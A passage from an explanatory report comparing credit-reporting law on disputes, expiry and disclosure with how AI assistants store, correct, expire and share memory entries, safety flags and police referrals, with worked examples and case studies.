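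A proper investigation also takes time. TransUnion expected its clerks, who earned $7.50 an hour, to complete ten investigations an hour, which allowed six minutes and 75 cents of labour for each. ProPublica reported that in 2021 the company had 171 workers responding to disputes over 38 million entries. If those workers had looked at every entry themselves over 250 eight-hour days, they would have had about 32 seconds for each. TransUnion says it has since added staff but won't give a number.

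People who lose a dispute often remain unconvinced. In 2015 the FTC followed up on its 2012 study of credit report accuracy. Researchers interviewed 121 of the 179 participants with unresolved disputes, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC continues to press concerns about credit report accuracy in follow-up report* (2015). Of those interviewed, 37 now accepted the original information, while 84 still thought at least some of it was wrong. The FTC reported that half of the 84 planned to give up anyway.

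The follow-up relied on what people believed, so it can't show how many were right. Still, 31% changed their minds, which suggests that a fair number of disputes are mistaken. But an agency that assumed everyone who stopped disputing was satisfied would be wrong about the 42 people who still disagreed and were giving up. The study also found that deleted information had reappeared for only two people, about 1% of those whose reports had been changed. This suggests that reinsertion was uncommon, although two cases are too few for a precise rate.

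Outside pressure seems to affect how credit bureaus handle complaints. Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints sent through the CFPB in the consumer's favour in 2024, but less than 1% in 2025, when the Trump administration was cutting back the CFPB's work. Equifax, which had to reform its dispute process under the order, had no similar decline. The many disputes from credit-repair companies may explain part of Experian's fall, but Equifax presumably received many of the same complaints.

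### Correcting an assistant's memory

A user can correct an entry in ChatGPT's memory, such as "User is often late paying rent", without a bank or landlord agreeing that it is wrong. The same is true in Claude, and Anthropic states that a change to a topic in memory applies to all later conversations.

Removing the claim from ChatGPT permanently takes more work, because "Don't mention this again" doesn't delete the source and an entry can remain after the chat it came from is gone. OpenAI advises users to delete the entry and the chat, then remove the information from everywhere else it appears, including the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. Maya might have to track down a budget spreadsheet and disconnect her Gmail because it contains a rent reminder.

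If Maya misses one of these, the background process could reach the same conclusion again. OpenAI similarly warns that if users turn memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats. Claude starts from scratch after a full memory reset, but on paid plans it can still search old chats, so it could find Maya's original remark if she asked about her rent.

Providers face the same choice as Equifax between suppressing a deleted item and erasing it. If the system erases Maya's entry, the background process could write it again. The system could instead keep a note that "User rejects the claim that she is often late with rent", but a model that reads this note might still treat her more cautiously. A safer design would keep the rejected claim where the answering model can't see it and use separate software to compare new entries with it. This would be harder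 than matching debts, because the claim might return as "User struggles with monthly costs", which shares almost no words with the original. OpenAI doesn't explain whether "Don't mention this again" works this way, and it promises only fewer references.

Maya might do better to replace the entry than to delete it. An entry such as "User was late with the rent in May and has paid on time since" would give the background process evidence newer than the old chat. That might not be enough, since the models in Sun and colleagues' pilot kept inferences that later messages had contradicted.

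Some users may not realise that a correction is needed. Zhang and colleagues found that people who thought memory lasted for only one conversation would start a new chat to "reset" ChatGPT when it got stuck on a flawed instruction. With persistent memory, the new chat could begin with the same mistaken entry. Participants wanted to review, edit and delete entries, and to have a say in what the system inferred about them.

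A correction may also leave no record. Anthropic does not log individual members' memory edits on its workplace plans. This protects employees' privacy, but an employee who fixed a false entry in March could have trouble showing that a report Claude drafted in February had relied on it. The CFPB made a related criticism of Equifax, whose staff had to piece together the results of past disputes from several systems.

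### When the assistant has already acted

Correcting an entry doesn't undo what an assistant has already done with it. Suppose Maya's agent has read the note about late rent and written to three landlords, offering each a larger deposit than they asked for. If she then corrects the note, the agent's next letter will be different, but the first three offers still stand.

*Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on spoken assistants, describes a similar problem on a much shorter timescale, when a speaker changes a request after the system has begun to act on it. The survey uses "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes part of lasting memory, a plan or a request that the system can carry out. Before that point, the system can simply revise its interpretation, but afterwards it also has to correct whatever it built on the earlier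 version.

Some early spoken-dialogue systems stored partial interpretations as linked units, so that a change to one also changed the parts of the system that had used it. An assistant's memory could work similarly. If an agent drafted letters to landlords, for example, each letter would link to the memory entries it was based on, and correcting an entry would put the unsent letters that used it on hold. For letters already sent, the agent could list the landlords and offer to write to them again. Xu and colleagues point out that decisions are harder to trace when one model listens, plans and acts, so adding such links to current assistants may not be easy.

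Credit law gives people a limited way to have corrections passed on. After an agency deletes a disputed item, the person can ask it to notify anyone who received the item in a report during the past six months, or the past two years if the report was for a job. But the person has to know about this right and name the recipients. An AI agent that recorded which profile entries it used for each action could identify the recipients itself.

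### Contesting a safety flag

Clicking the thumbs-down button doesn't immediately lift OpenAI's account-level checks, but users can contact support. OpenAI asks for the exact safety message, the model, the time, the request ID if there is one, and a short description of the task with sensitive details removed. This works well for a complaint about one blocked answer but less well for account-level checks, because the user doesn't know which requests the system counted. OpenAI also suggests asking the model for less and leaving out unnecessary technical details, which might get the user an answer but doesn't correct the record.

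A wrong age prediction is easier to overturn than a wrong judgment about why someone asked how to break into a server. The user can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document, but neither can show the reason for a question.

A security tester could support her dispute with her client's written permission, or show that she controls the server by placing a file on it that the provider has specified. A biologist could supply a letter from her laboratory. Such evidence would show a legitimate reason for particular requests, but it wouldn't prove what the person intended. A tester with permission to attack one bank could use the same answers against another. A nurse's registration would explain why she asked about overdoses, but it wouldn't show that she wasn't at risk herself. A hobbyist or a novelist may have no documents to offer.

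Requiring users to prove their intent would therefore fail many innocent people and let some guilty ones through. It would be more practical to record what the user did. Both sides can check an entry such as "Asked on 3 March for code to exploit a named weakness" against the conversation, whereas "Tries to obtain attack code" adds a judgment about motive that neither side can verify. The first entry also gives the user something specific to answer, for example by showing that she had permission to test that system on that date.

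### Whether an inference can be inaccurate

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected without undue delay. They can also have incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement of their own. A company normally has a month to respond and can extend this by two months for complex requests. Article 18 lets the person demand that the company stop using a disputed record for most purposes while it checks the record. The company can still use the record to protect someone else's rights, which might cover a record of threats against another person.

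These rules are easy to apply to a wrong date of birth but harder to apply to an entry like "User is bad with money", because the provider could argue that it is an opinion and so can't be inaccurate. The CJEU considered a similar problem in December 2017 in *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (C-434/16), under the directive that preceded the GDPR. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The court ruled that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, even though the comments were opinions.

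However, the right to correction did not allow Nowak to change his wrong answers afterwards. The court judged accuracy by the data's purpose, and the script's purpose was to show what he knew on the day of the exam. The script could still be inaccurate if, for example, someone had mixed it up with another candidate's, or if the comments didn't properly record the examiner's assessment.

A provider could use this reasoning to defend a safety flag, arguing that a record of a classifier's "dangerous" rating is accurate even if the request was innocent, just as a harsh comment is an accurate record of what the examiner thought. The user could then challenge a flag that belonged to someone else, but not one that was merely unfair. Maya could reply that the purpose of the record matters. A wrong answer is useful to an examiner, but a false claim about her rent doesn't help an assistant give her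 suitable advice. Her argument would be strongest if the profile stated the inference as a fact, and weaker if the entry read, "The system estimated from three conversations that the user may have trouble paying rent." A provider could therefore make its entries both more honest and harder to challenge by labelling guesses as guesses.

Several American appeals courts have gone further by treating a technically true entry as inaccurate if it is misleading, as the judge in *Norman* noted. For example, a report that a lender repossessed a car would be true but misleading if the lender had no right to take it. By the same reasoning, "User asked which medicines are dangerous in overdose" could count as inaccurate if it leaves out that the user is a nurse. These rulings interpret the FCRA, so they don't settle what Article 16 means or whether any such rule covers assistants.

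The Austrian privacy group noyb has brought two complaints against OpenAI about false statements by ChatGPT. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block it, which would also block other information about the person. The Irish Data Protection Commission received this complaint in September 2024 and was still handling it in March 2025. The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, was on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely said he had been convicted of murdering two of his children, in a story that included true details such as his home town.

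Both complaints are about what the model generates from its training, where there is no single entry to edit. OpenAI couldn't easily give the same answer about a memory entry or an account flag, because it can change these without retraining the model. But noyb also objects to hiding a false statement without removing it, and "Don't mention this again" raises the same concern for memory.

### Options between erasing a record and being stuck with it

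If users could erase their own safety records, the records would do little to protect other people. A man who wanted to hurt a former colleague could delete his safety summary before asking where the colleague lived. But without a way to contest the record, an innocent nurse could end up in Cushman's position, with a company that keeps confirming its own mistake.

One compromise is to let users attach a statement to their record, as credit law does. In a credit file the statement may have little effect, since a lender who looks only at a score might never read it. It could have more influence on an assistant, because software can put it into the model's context along with the record. A nurse could write, "I look after overdose patients and ask about this for work." A suicidal user or a criminal could write the same thing, so the model would have to treat the statement as an unproven claim,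 and the provider would need to test whether a false one could get the model to drop its safeguards. A convincing statement might be enough to lift a mild consequence such as a slower response, but if the record concerns a threat to someone's life, the statement should at most prompt a review.

Human review would deal with Cushman's problem if the reviewer examined new evidence. Someone who sees only the classifier's score will probably agree with it, so the reviewer should read the original conversation and the user's explanation before seeing the score. The workload would be manageable if providers reserved review for serious penalties. In the earlier invented example, a detector flagged 10,940 of a million accounts. If every one of those users appealed once a year and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take about 3,650 hours a year, or roughly two full-time reviewers. Repeated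 appeals would add to the workload, and users would have to let a stranger read conversations that might be very private.

Providers could also remove any mark that they fail to verify by a deadline. Under the FCRA's version of this rule, delay counts against the agency and not the person. But the rule also rewards people for disputing everything, which is how some credit-repair companies try to remove true debts. The CFPB also found that Equifax sometimes deleted accounts after missing the deadline, whether or not the furnisher had confirmed them. Attackers would have good reason to dispute the marks on their profiles, and a provider with too few reviewers would end up removing those marks.

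Automatically removing every unverified record can hurt honest people too. Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, told ProPublica that he couldn't refinance his home or car after ten years of mortgage payments disappeared from his credit history. The credit agencies refused to restore them. An assistant provider that removed records this way could delete the evidence that a security tester had permission for her work.

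Whether a provider keeps a disputed mark during review should depend on what the mark does. It could drop an unverified mark that only slows responses, because wrongly dropping it would do little harm. It should keep a recent summary about suicide or violence while a person reviews it, but limit its effect to closely related requests. A person should make any decision to block someone indefinitely from the start, and there should be a way to reverse it. Under OpenAI's biology and chemistry rules, even a successful appeal might not restore an app user's access, because the company can't currently unblock individuals.

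## How long a mark stays on the record

A borrower can't remove a true debt from a credit file by disputing it, but the entry usually expires. AI providers also put time limits on some of their records. However, OpenAI publishes few of these periods, and users can extend some restrictions just by continuing their normal work.

### Expiry dates in credit reports

Under the U.S. Code, a reporting agency must leave most negative information out of its reports after seven years. This includes missed payments, debts in collection and civil suits such as eviction cases, although suits and arrests can stay until the statute of limitations runs out if that takes longer. Bankruptcies stay for ten years, a period Congress cut from 14 in 1978. Criminal convictions also had a seven-year limit until Congress removed it in 1998.

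The limits don't apply to reports for a loan or life insurance policy of $150,000 or more, or for a job that pays at least $75,000. Congress set those amounts in 1996, so the exemption now covers many ordinary mortgages and salaries.

The law also sets when the seven years begin. Suppose Maya stops paying a store card on 1 January 2026 and never catches up. If the debt goes to collection, the period starts 180 days after the missed payment and ends in mid-2033. Selling the debt to another collector in 2030 would not restart the period.

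One reason to let a mark expire is that old trouble is weaker evidence about a person than recent trouble. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, notes that the usual causes of bankruptcy, such as medical bills, job loss and divorce, tend to matter less as time passes. This supports having a time limit but not any particular number of years. Blattner, Hartwig and Nelson (2022), in *Information Design in Consumer Credit Markets*, find little guidance in economics on how long a credit registry should keep a default on record. They remark that the seven-year rule resembles the biblical command to release debts every seven years.

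The credit rule on expiry binds only reporting agencies. According to Musto, a bank with its own record of a customer's bankruptcy could apparently still refuse that customer a card 12 years later. An AI provider also relies on its own records, so even an exact copy of the credit rule would not require it to delete anything.

### Sealing eviction records

Many states restrict access to eviction records well before seven years have passed. *Eviction Record Sealing and Expungement* (Hussein, 2026) lists 18 states and the District of Columbia with laws that seal these records (hide them from the public) or expunge (erase) them. States do this mainly because landlords often reject anyone with an eviction filing, whatever the outcome of the case. Arizona's law, for example, covers cases that the landlord dropped, the court dismissed or the tenant won, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Landlords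 cry foul as more states seal eviction records*. Other laws seal a record after a set time or once the tenant has paid what the court ordered.

Landlords lose a possible warning about unpaid rent when a state seals these records. That is a reasonable objection to sealing cases the landlord won, but a much weaker objection to sealing cases the tenant won.

Sealing may also come too late. Upturn warns that screening companies copy eviction records as soon as landlords file cases, while many laws allow sealing only afterwards. Under a temporary law, Illinois automatically sealed new eviction cases from May 2021 to March 2022 and retroactively sealed those from earlier in the pandemic. In *The “Scarlet E”*, Liao, Ortuzar and colleagues (2025) compared court records from Cook County with a commercial database of the kind landlords use. Only 0.4% of the cases sealed at filing appeared in the database,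 but nearly all the retroactively sealed cases were still there.

After automatic sealing ended, tenants with new, public cases were 5.5 percentage points more likely to move within a year than tenants with sealed ones. They were also 3.1 points more likely to be living with friends or relatives because of hardship. The researchers found no effect on the use of homelessness services. A public record therefore seems to make it harder to rent a home, but not usually to cause homelessness.

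An assistant could have the same problem as Illinois if a background process copied a mark into another record before the original expired.

### How forgetting changes incentives

*Bankruptcy* (Elul and Gottardi, 2015) presents a mathematical model in which entrepreneurs borrow repeatedly for risky projects, and lenders can't fully observe how risky the borrowers are or how hard they work. In the model, borrowers have less reason to work hard before a default if it will later be erased from their record, because the punishment for failure is weaker. After a default, erasing it improves the borrower's reputation, which gives them something to lose and therefore a reason to work harder.

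In a 2007 version of the paper, Elul and Gottardi concluded that the best law requires some forgetting if borrowers are patient enough and low effort is not too wasteful. They also found that the government would have to enforce it because no lender would forget old defaults voluntarily. A lender that ignored them would presumably attract the borrowers its competitors had turned away.

AI providers have some incentive to let marks expire, because a user who is tired of being treated as a suspect can move to a competitor. OpenAI chose to make its safety summaries temporary. But a provider gets blamed if it forgets a real threat, while an outdated mark mostly harms the user, so providers could easily keep marks for too long.

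### What happened when credit records disappeared

Musto used Experian credit reports from the 1990s to test the effects of forgetting. One of his two datasets followed about 44,000 people with a past bankruptcy on their reports and 20,000 without one. A bankruptcy mark disappears on a legal schedule, not because the person's circumstances have changed, so he could compare the year of removal with other years after a bankruptcy.

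People with otherwise good records gained the most, while the lowest scorers gained almost nothing. Those who had scored between the 40th and 50th percentiles of the general population moved up by 19 percentile points on average. In a slightly broader group of high scorers, credit card limits rose by about $1,800.

Musto's second dataset tracked people monthly, but only 96 of them lost the mark early enough for him to follow them for two years. The improvement in their scores disappeared within a year, and after 18 months the scores were lower than the original ones had predicted. In the first dataset, by September 1997 people who had lost the mark owed about $8,200 more than their earlier debts and scores predicted, and were more likely to be behind on payments. Musto concludes that hiding the bankruptcies led to too much lending. However, his long-run comparison was with people who had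 no bankruptcy on file, so part of the difference may come from risks the original scores missed.

A change in Sweden shows the harm of keeping a mark longer. Swedish law requires credit registries to delete each default after three years. Until October 2003, the registries did this on 31 December of the third year. After a computer upgrade, they deleted each default exactly three years after recording it. Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, studied 15,232 pawnshop borrowers who had defaulted in 2000 or 2001. Those who defaulted early in 2000 kept the mark several months longer than those who defaulted early in 2001. The change made little difference to people who defaulted late in the year, so they served as a comparison.

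The change shortened the time a mark stayed on the record by about 5.5 months on average for the affected group. It also raised the share employed for the whole year by 2.8 percentage points, from a base of 43%. Bos and colleagues estimate that each extra year with a mark cost about $1,000 in wages, roughly four times the reduction in credit. The abstract of the published version, Bos and colleagues (2018), reports an employment effect of three points for a full additional year, which is smaller than 2.8 points for 5.5 months would imply. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its direction. The people studied were also pawnshop borrowers, who are poorer than most Swedes.

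Swedish employers could see that a person had defaulted but not how many times. Bos and colleagues suggest that this was unfair to people with few defaults, because employers couldn't distinguish them from people with many. An account flag that doesn't record severity could cause the same problem.

Bos and Nakamura (2013), in *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?*, found that fewer than 27% of these people defaulted again within two years of the mark's removal, under either the old or the new rule. But longer retention did make default less likely, so the mark also seems to have had some deterrent effect.

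In the United States, by contrast, *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, by the economist Will Dobbie and colleagues, found that removing bankruptcy marks had little effect on employment or earnings, although it led to large increases in borrowing. The hidden bankruptcies still predicted trouble with credit, but not job performance. The American marks were seven to ten years old, compared with about three in Sweden, which may explain some of the difference. The result also suggests that a mark can help predict one kind of behaviour but not another. OpenAI would need evidence that a high volume of cybersecurity requests predicts misuse in other areas before letting that pattern affect every request from an account.

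### When forgetting hurts people with clean records

In 2012, credit bureaus in Chile had to stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, about a fifth of the country's adults. Andres Liberman, Christopher Neilson, Luis Opazo and Seth Zimmerman studied the consequences in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (2018). They used machine learning to estimate how the deletion changed the risk that lenders would predict for each borrower. Lenders could no longer tell people who had defaulted from similar people who had always paid, so many of the defaulters looked safer and the people who had always paid looked riskier.

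Borrowing rose by 11.8% among people who looked safer after the deletion and fell by 6.4% among those who looked riskier. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%. Predicted risk rose most for poorer people who had not defaulted but had short credit histories. In Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable*, Zimmerman argues that policies restricting information often "hurt the kinds of people you intend to help".

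A similar shift happened in the United States in 2017, when the big credit agencies removed public records other than bankruptcies from their reports. According to *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, credit card limits rose by 6% for people whose records were removed, and so did their card debt. Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted from parts of the market where the records were common to parts where they were rare.

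These results show that forgetting can shift suspicion from individuals to groups. If a provider stopped keeping flags on individual accounts, it might apply stricter checks to everyone who asks about network security, including people it would never have flagged. The results don't show that seven years is too short, however. Blattner and colleagues' preliminary estimate is that less detailed credit histories would substantially help Americans with old defaults or no history, at only a modest overall cost.

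### The limits OpenAI publishes

OpenAI gives exact periods for some of its memory records but not for the safety records that can restrict a user.

| Record | Published limit |
|---|---|
| Account-level checks | Temporary, with no single duration |
| Safety summaries | "Only for a limited time" |
| Logs of deleted saved memories | Up to 30 days |
| Information remembered from past chats, after the user turns off "Reference chat history" | Scheduled for deletion within 30 days |

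Both 30-day periods begin only when the user deletes something or changes a setting. OpenAI's help page on memory gives no maximum age for an entry that the user leaves alone.

OpenAI has some reason to keep the length of a cybersecurity flag secret, since an attacker who knew it lasted exactly seven days could wait until the eighth. But it could publish a maximum, such as 60 days without new risky activity, and keep the usual period secret. An honest user would then know the latest that the flag could end.

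A provider could also measure how long a mark stays useful. It could take accounts whose marks are a week, a month and six months old, and compare their rates of later confirmed misuse with the rate on similar accounts that were never marked. Once the rates were the same, keeping the mark would do nothing for safety. OpenAI has published no such figures.

### How a temporary flag can become nearly permanent

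New activity that looks risky can extend OpenAI's account-level checks. In a simplified, invented example, a security tester's harmless work trips a detector at random, once every five days on average, and each trigger starts or restarts a seven-day flag.

The tester is flagged on a given day if there was at least one trigger in the previous seven days. A seven-day period contains an average of 7/5, or 1.4, triggers. If triggers are independent, the chance of none in that period is e^(−7/5), or about 25%, so the tester is flagged about 75% of the time. In general, the flagged share of time is 1 − e^(−*T*/*m*), where *T* is the length of the flag in days and *m* is the average number of days between triggers.

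| Average time between false triggers | 1-day flag | 7-day flag | 30-day flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 18% | 75% | 99.8% |
| 14 days | 7% | 39% | 88% |
| 30 days | 3% | 21% | 63% |

Each unbroken period under a flag also lasts longer than the rule suggests. Its average length is *m*(e^(*T*/*m*) − 1), which is about 15 days for the tester's seven-day flag. With a 30-day flag and the same work, the average would be about five and a half years.

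These are not estimates for OpenAI's system, whose account-level checks respond to a high volume of risky-looking requests rather than a single trigger. OpenAI hasn't published the threshold. Real work also comes in bursts, which would leave longer gaps between flags. But the example shows that you can't work out how long an account will stay flagged from the length of one flag unless you also know what renews it.

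Sweden's mark for unpaid debts is similar in that it stays on a person's report until every default has expired. But it renews only when another default is recorded, while the tester's flag can renew when the same detector repeats its mistake about the same job.

Even if triggers during a seven-day flag didn't extend it, the tester would still be flagged 58% of the time, with an average of five clear days after every seven flagged ones. Excluding work that a reviewer has found harmless would help more. For example, if the tester showed that a client had authorised a weekly scan, later runs of that scan would not renew the flag, but a request to attack a different company's server still could.

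## When the record reaches third parties, and which laws then apply

An expiry date does little to protect a person once someone else has a copy of the record. If OpenAI sends a user's messages to the police in March and its own flag on the account expires in April, the police still have the messages. In the United States, which laws apply to a record also depends largely on where it goes, because the FCRA covers reports a company supplies to others, not the notes it keeps for its own use.

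### Referrals to the police

In June 2025 OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence and banned it, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, then 18, killed two family members and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before dying by suicide. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* that the province sued OpenAI in September for failing to notify the authorities.

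British Columbia's main allegation is that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders overruled members of the safety team who recommended contacting the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian. OpenAI says the conversations justified a ban but did not meet its higher internal threshold for a referral, according to 정 (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a Korean column on the legal questions. The company denies that particular executives took part in the decision. Altman apologised to the community in April for not alerting the police, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI is liable. Nobody has yet proved in court how specific the conversations were or whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

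The ban had little effect. After the attack, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had found a second account belonging to the attacker. It also said that it would have referred the first account to the police under its revised criteria.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current process. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context, including the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

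That wording is close to the company's earlier policy. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reported that human reviewers could already refer someone who posed an imminent threat. The more important change is probably in what counts as evidence, since the April policy allows a referral even if the user has not named a target, weapon or time. This could catch a careful attacker, but it also raises the risk that reviewers will misjudge someone who is angry or writing fiction.

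OpenAI made over 200 such referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say which countries were involved, how many referrals led to charges or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The number therefore can't show whether OpenAI refers too many people or too few. The company has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including error rates or referral counts by country.

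A referral to law enforcement can lead to detention, as it did in a case that OpenAI cites as a success. A 36-year-old farmer in Brazil allegedly used ChatGPT for two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. According to the news report that Rijo summarises, OpenAI gave information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son.

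His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI passed on only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators would have had trouble telling whether he raised suicide himself, was answering a suggestion, or wrote the messages as part of an agreed story. The messages might be alarming in any context, and a threat to a child is a strong reason to act quickly. But OpenAI stores both sides of the conversation, so it could send the replies at the same time.

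A user can appeal a ban, and OpenAI can reverse it. The April policy describes no similar remedy for a mistaken referral to the police, and OpenAI could not fully provide one because it doesn't control the records they keep. It could at least send a correction to every agency it had contacted, as a credit agency must do on request after deleting a disputed item.

Parents are another group of recipients. They can link their account to a teenager's and may receive an alert if OpenAI's system and its reviewers detect acute distress. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI extended the alerts in July to cover accounts it has deactivated for violating its rules on violence. It is also working on alerts for accounts it pauses because the teenager repeatedly discussed violence. Parents can't read the conversations, so after an alert they know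 OpenAI's judgment but have to ask the teenager what was said.

According to 정, a provider that finds a threat risks a negligence claim if it stays silent and a breach-of-privacy claim if it reports the threat. A provider that never looked for threats might face less blame than one that did. The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge, which include 37 by victims, families and school staff as well as the province's, will probably push providers to report more, because a missed attack leads to a far larger claim than a mistaken report.

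### Government requests and court orders

The police themselves can also ask for records. The table combines figures for the second half of 2025 from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* with newer counts from its *Trust & transparency*.

| Type of request | Requests, July–December 2025 | Requests that led to disclosure | Accounts disclosed | Requests, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
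| Non-content, such as account details | 224 | 146 | 307 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 84 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

Requests for content roughly doubled, and the other two types nearly tripled. The totals are still tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI does not report whether the content it disclosed included memory entries, account flags or safety summaries. Memory is stored text about a named account, so an order for everything OpenAI holds on a user could presumably cover it. An investigator might then take a memory entry such as "User is often late paying rent" for something the user had said.

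Many more reports concern child sexual abuse. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find, so OpenAI has much less discretion over these reports than over whether to report a threat of violence.

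Courts can also order disclosure in civil cases, even when the users are not part of the dispute. In the copyright lawsuit by the New York Times and other publishers, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The publishers wanted to see how ChatGPT used their articles, not to judge anyone's character, but users could not have prevented the disclosure by behaving well.

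### Employers, advertisers and merchants

An employer might have a good reason to export its staff's memory entries from a Claude workplace plan, such as a legal duty to preserve documents. But the export could also show a manager that an employee is looking for another job or finds a colleague difficult. Employers' access to these entries is documented, but how often they use it to judge their staff is not publicly known.

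Companies that sell advertising mostly use profiles to choose adverts themselves, without giving the profiles to advertisers. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. If users allow personalised adverts, OpenAI can use their chats and memory to choose which ones they see. OpenAI says advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but not users' conversations or memories.

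An advertiser could still learn something about a user from a click. Suppose a lender pays to reach people who are discussing debt. When Maya clicks on its advert, the lender can guess what she was talking about, even though OpenAI told it nothing about her. If she then gives her name on the lender's website, the lender can connect the guess to her. This example is an inference from how targeted advertising works, not a documented practice in ChatGPT.

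The record can reach third parties more directly when an AI agent makes a purchase. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released in September 2025, is a technical standard for buying things through an assistant. Under the payment part of the original specification, the assistant's provider sends the merchant's payment processor the card details, a spending limit and a list of "risk signals". Each signal has a type, a numerical score and an action, which can be "authorized", "manual_review" or "blocked".

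The only type of signal in that version was card testing, in which a thief tests stolen card numbers to see which work. A processor can learn little about a buyer's character from a card-testing score, which describes a payment. But adding one new type would let the format carry a score based on an account's safety flags, and the processor might then decline an honest security tester's order for a keyboard. There is no public evidence that OpenAI sends such scores.

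### Three cases under the FCRA

A provider that passed a user's reputation score to a third party might come under the FCRA, which was written for credit agencies but does not name any industry. In one hypothetical case, a provider uses its own notes to restrict its own user. In a second, it sends a merchant a risk score for a customer. In a third, a landlord pays for an AI agent that compiles files on rental applicants.

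| Question | Restricting a user | Risk score for a merchant | File on rental applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the information concern credit, character, reputation or way of living? | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Does the provider communicate it to someone else? | No | Yes | Yes, if the provider runs the agent |
| Is it for a decision the Act covers? | Probably not | Arguable | Yes |
| Is the provider a reporting agency? | No | Perhaps, if it regularly sells or exchanges scores | Probably, if it regularly compiles files for a fee |
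| Does the exclusion for its own experiences apply? | Not needed | Depends on the data behind the score | No |
| Likely result | Not covered | Uncertain | Covered |

The restricted user has the weakest claim because the provider wrote the notes for itself and did not report them to a third party. She can't use the FCRA to demand an investigation, even if she has lost access to a tool she needs for work because of a false note.

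The merchant's score is harder to classify. Besides lending, the Act covers some transactions that a consumer starts, which might include buying a sofa. The FTC has treated companies that advise shops on whether to accept a customer's cheque as reporting agencies. Certegy paid $3.5 million to settle the FTC's allegations in 2013, and TeleCheck paid the same amount in 2014. A score that leads a merchant to refuse a customer looks similar. The provider could argue that its score only helps to detect stolen cards, so it concerns the payment and not whether the customer is eligible to buy.

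A provider could also rely on the Act's exclusion for reports that contain only a company's own "transactions or experiences" with the person. A provider that tells a merchant "this account has made 40 purchases and disputed none" is reporting its own experience. A provider that reports how many of a user's requests it has blocked is probably doing the same.

The exclusion fits memory less well. Maya told her assistant that she was late with the rent, but the late payment was a transaction between her and her landlord, and the provider experienced only the conversation. If the provider passed "User is often late paying rent" to another landlord, it would be reporting on her dealings with someone else, much as a credit agency does. An entry drawn from her Gmail account would be even further from the provider's own experience. The Act limits the exclusion to reports that consist "solely" of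 the provider's own experiences, so a score that mixes purchases with such entries would not qualify.

A provider outside the exclusion would not automatically be a reporting agency, because an agency has to do this kind of work regularly. A single disclosure to a merchant would not qualify, but a system in which providers and merchants exchanged scores might.

Using a language model to search court records on the rental applicants involves the same information and purpose as ordinary tenant screening. The remaining question is who compiles the file. If the agent's provider runs the searches as a service for many landlords, it looks like a reporting agency and would have to meet the Act's rules on accuracy, disclosure and disputes. If a landlord runs general-purpose software on her own computer and tells it what to search for, the provider can argue that she is using a tool to do her own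 research.

Which laws apply probably depends on whether a company regularly supplies third parties with information about people for decisions about credit, jobs, housing or similar matters.

### Spokeo and the limits of a disclaimer

A company can't avoid the Fair Credit Reporting Act just by writing that it is not a reporting agency. The website Spokeo sold profiles of people that combined public records with information from social networks and other sources, and could include a person's hobbies, ethnicity and religion. The FTC alleged that from 2008 to 2010 Spokeo marketed these profiles to recruiters and background-screening companies without following the Act.

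In 2010 Spokeo changed its terms to say that it was not a consumer reporting agency and that customers must not use its profiles for purposes covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act. According to the FTC, it did not cut off existing recruiter customers or check that they had stopped using the profiles for those purposes. In 2012 Spokeo agreed to pay $800,000 to settle the case, the FTC's first about selling internet and social media data for employment screening.

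Because the case ended in a settlement, it shows how the regulator read the law but not how a court would have ruled. It still matters for AI agents because their providers often prohibit sensitive uses in their terms. Such a ban would be more convincing from a company that blocked accounts used to screen tenants and had never advertised to landlords than from one that sold the service to property managers.

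### The lawsuit against Eightfold

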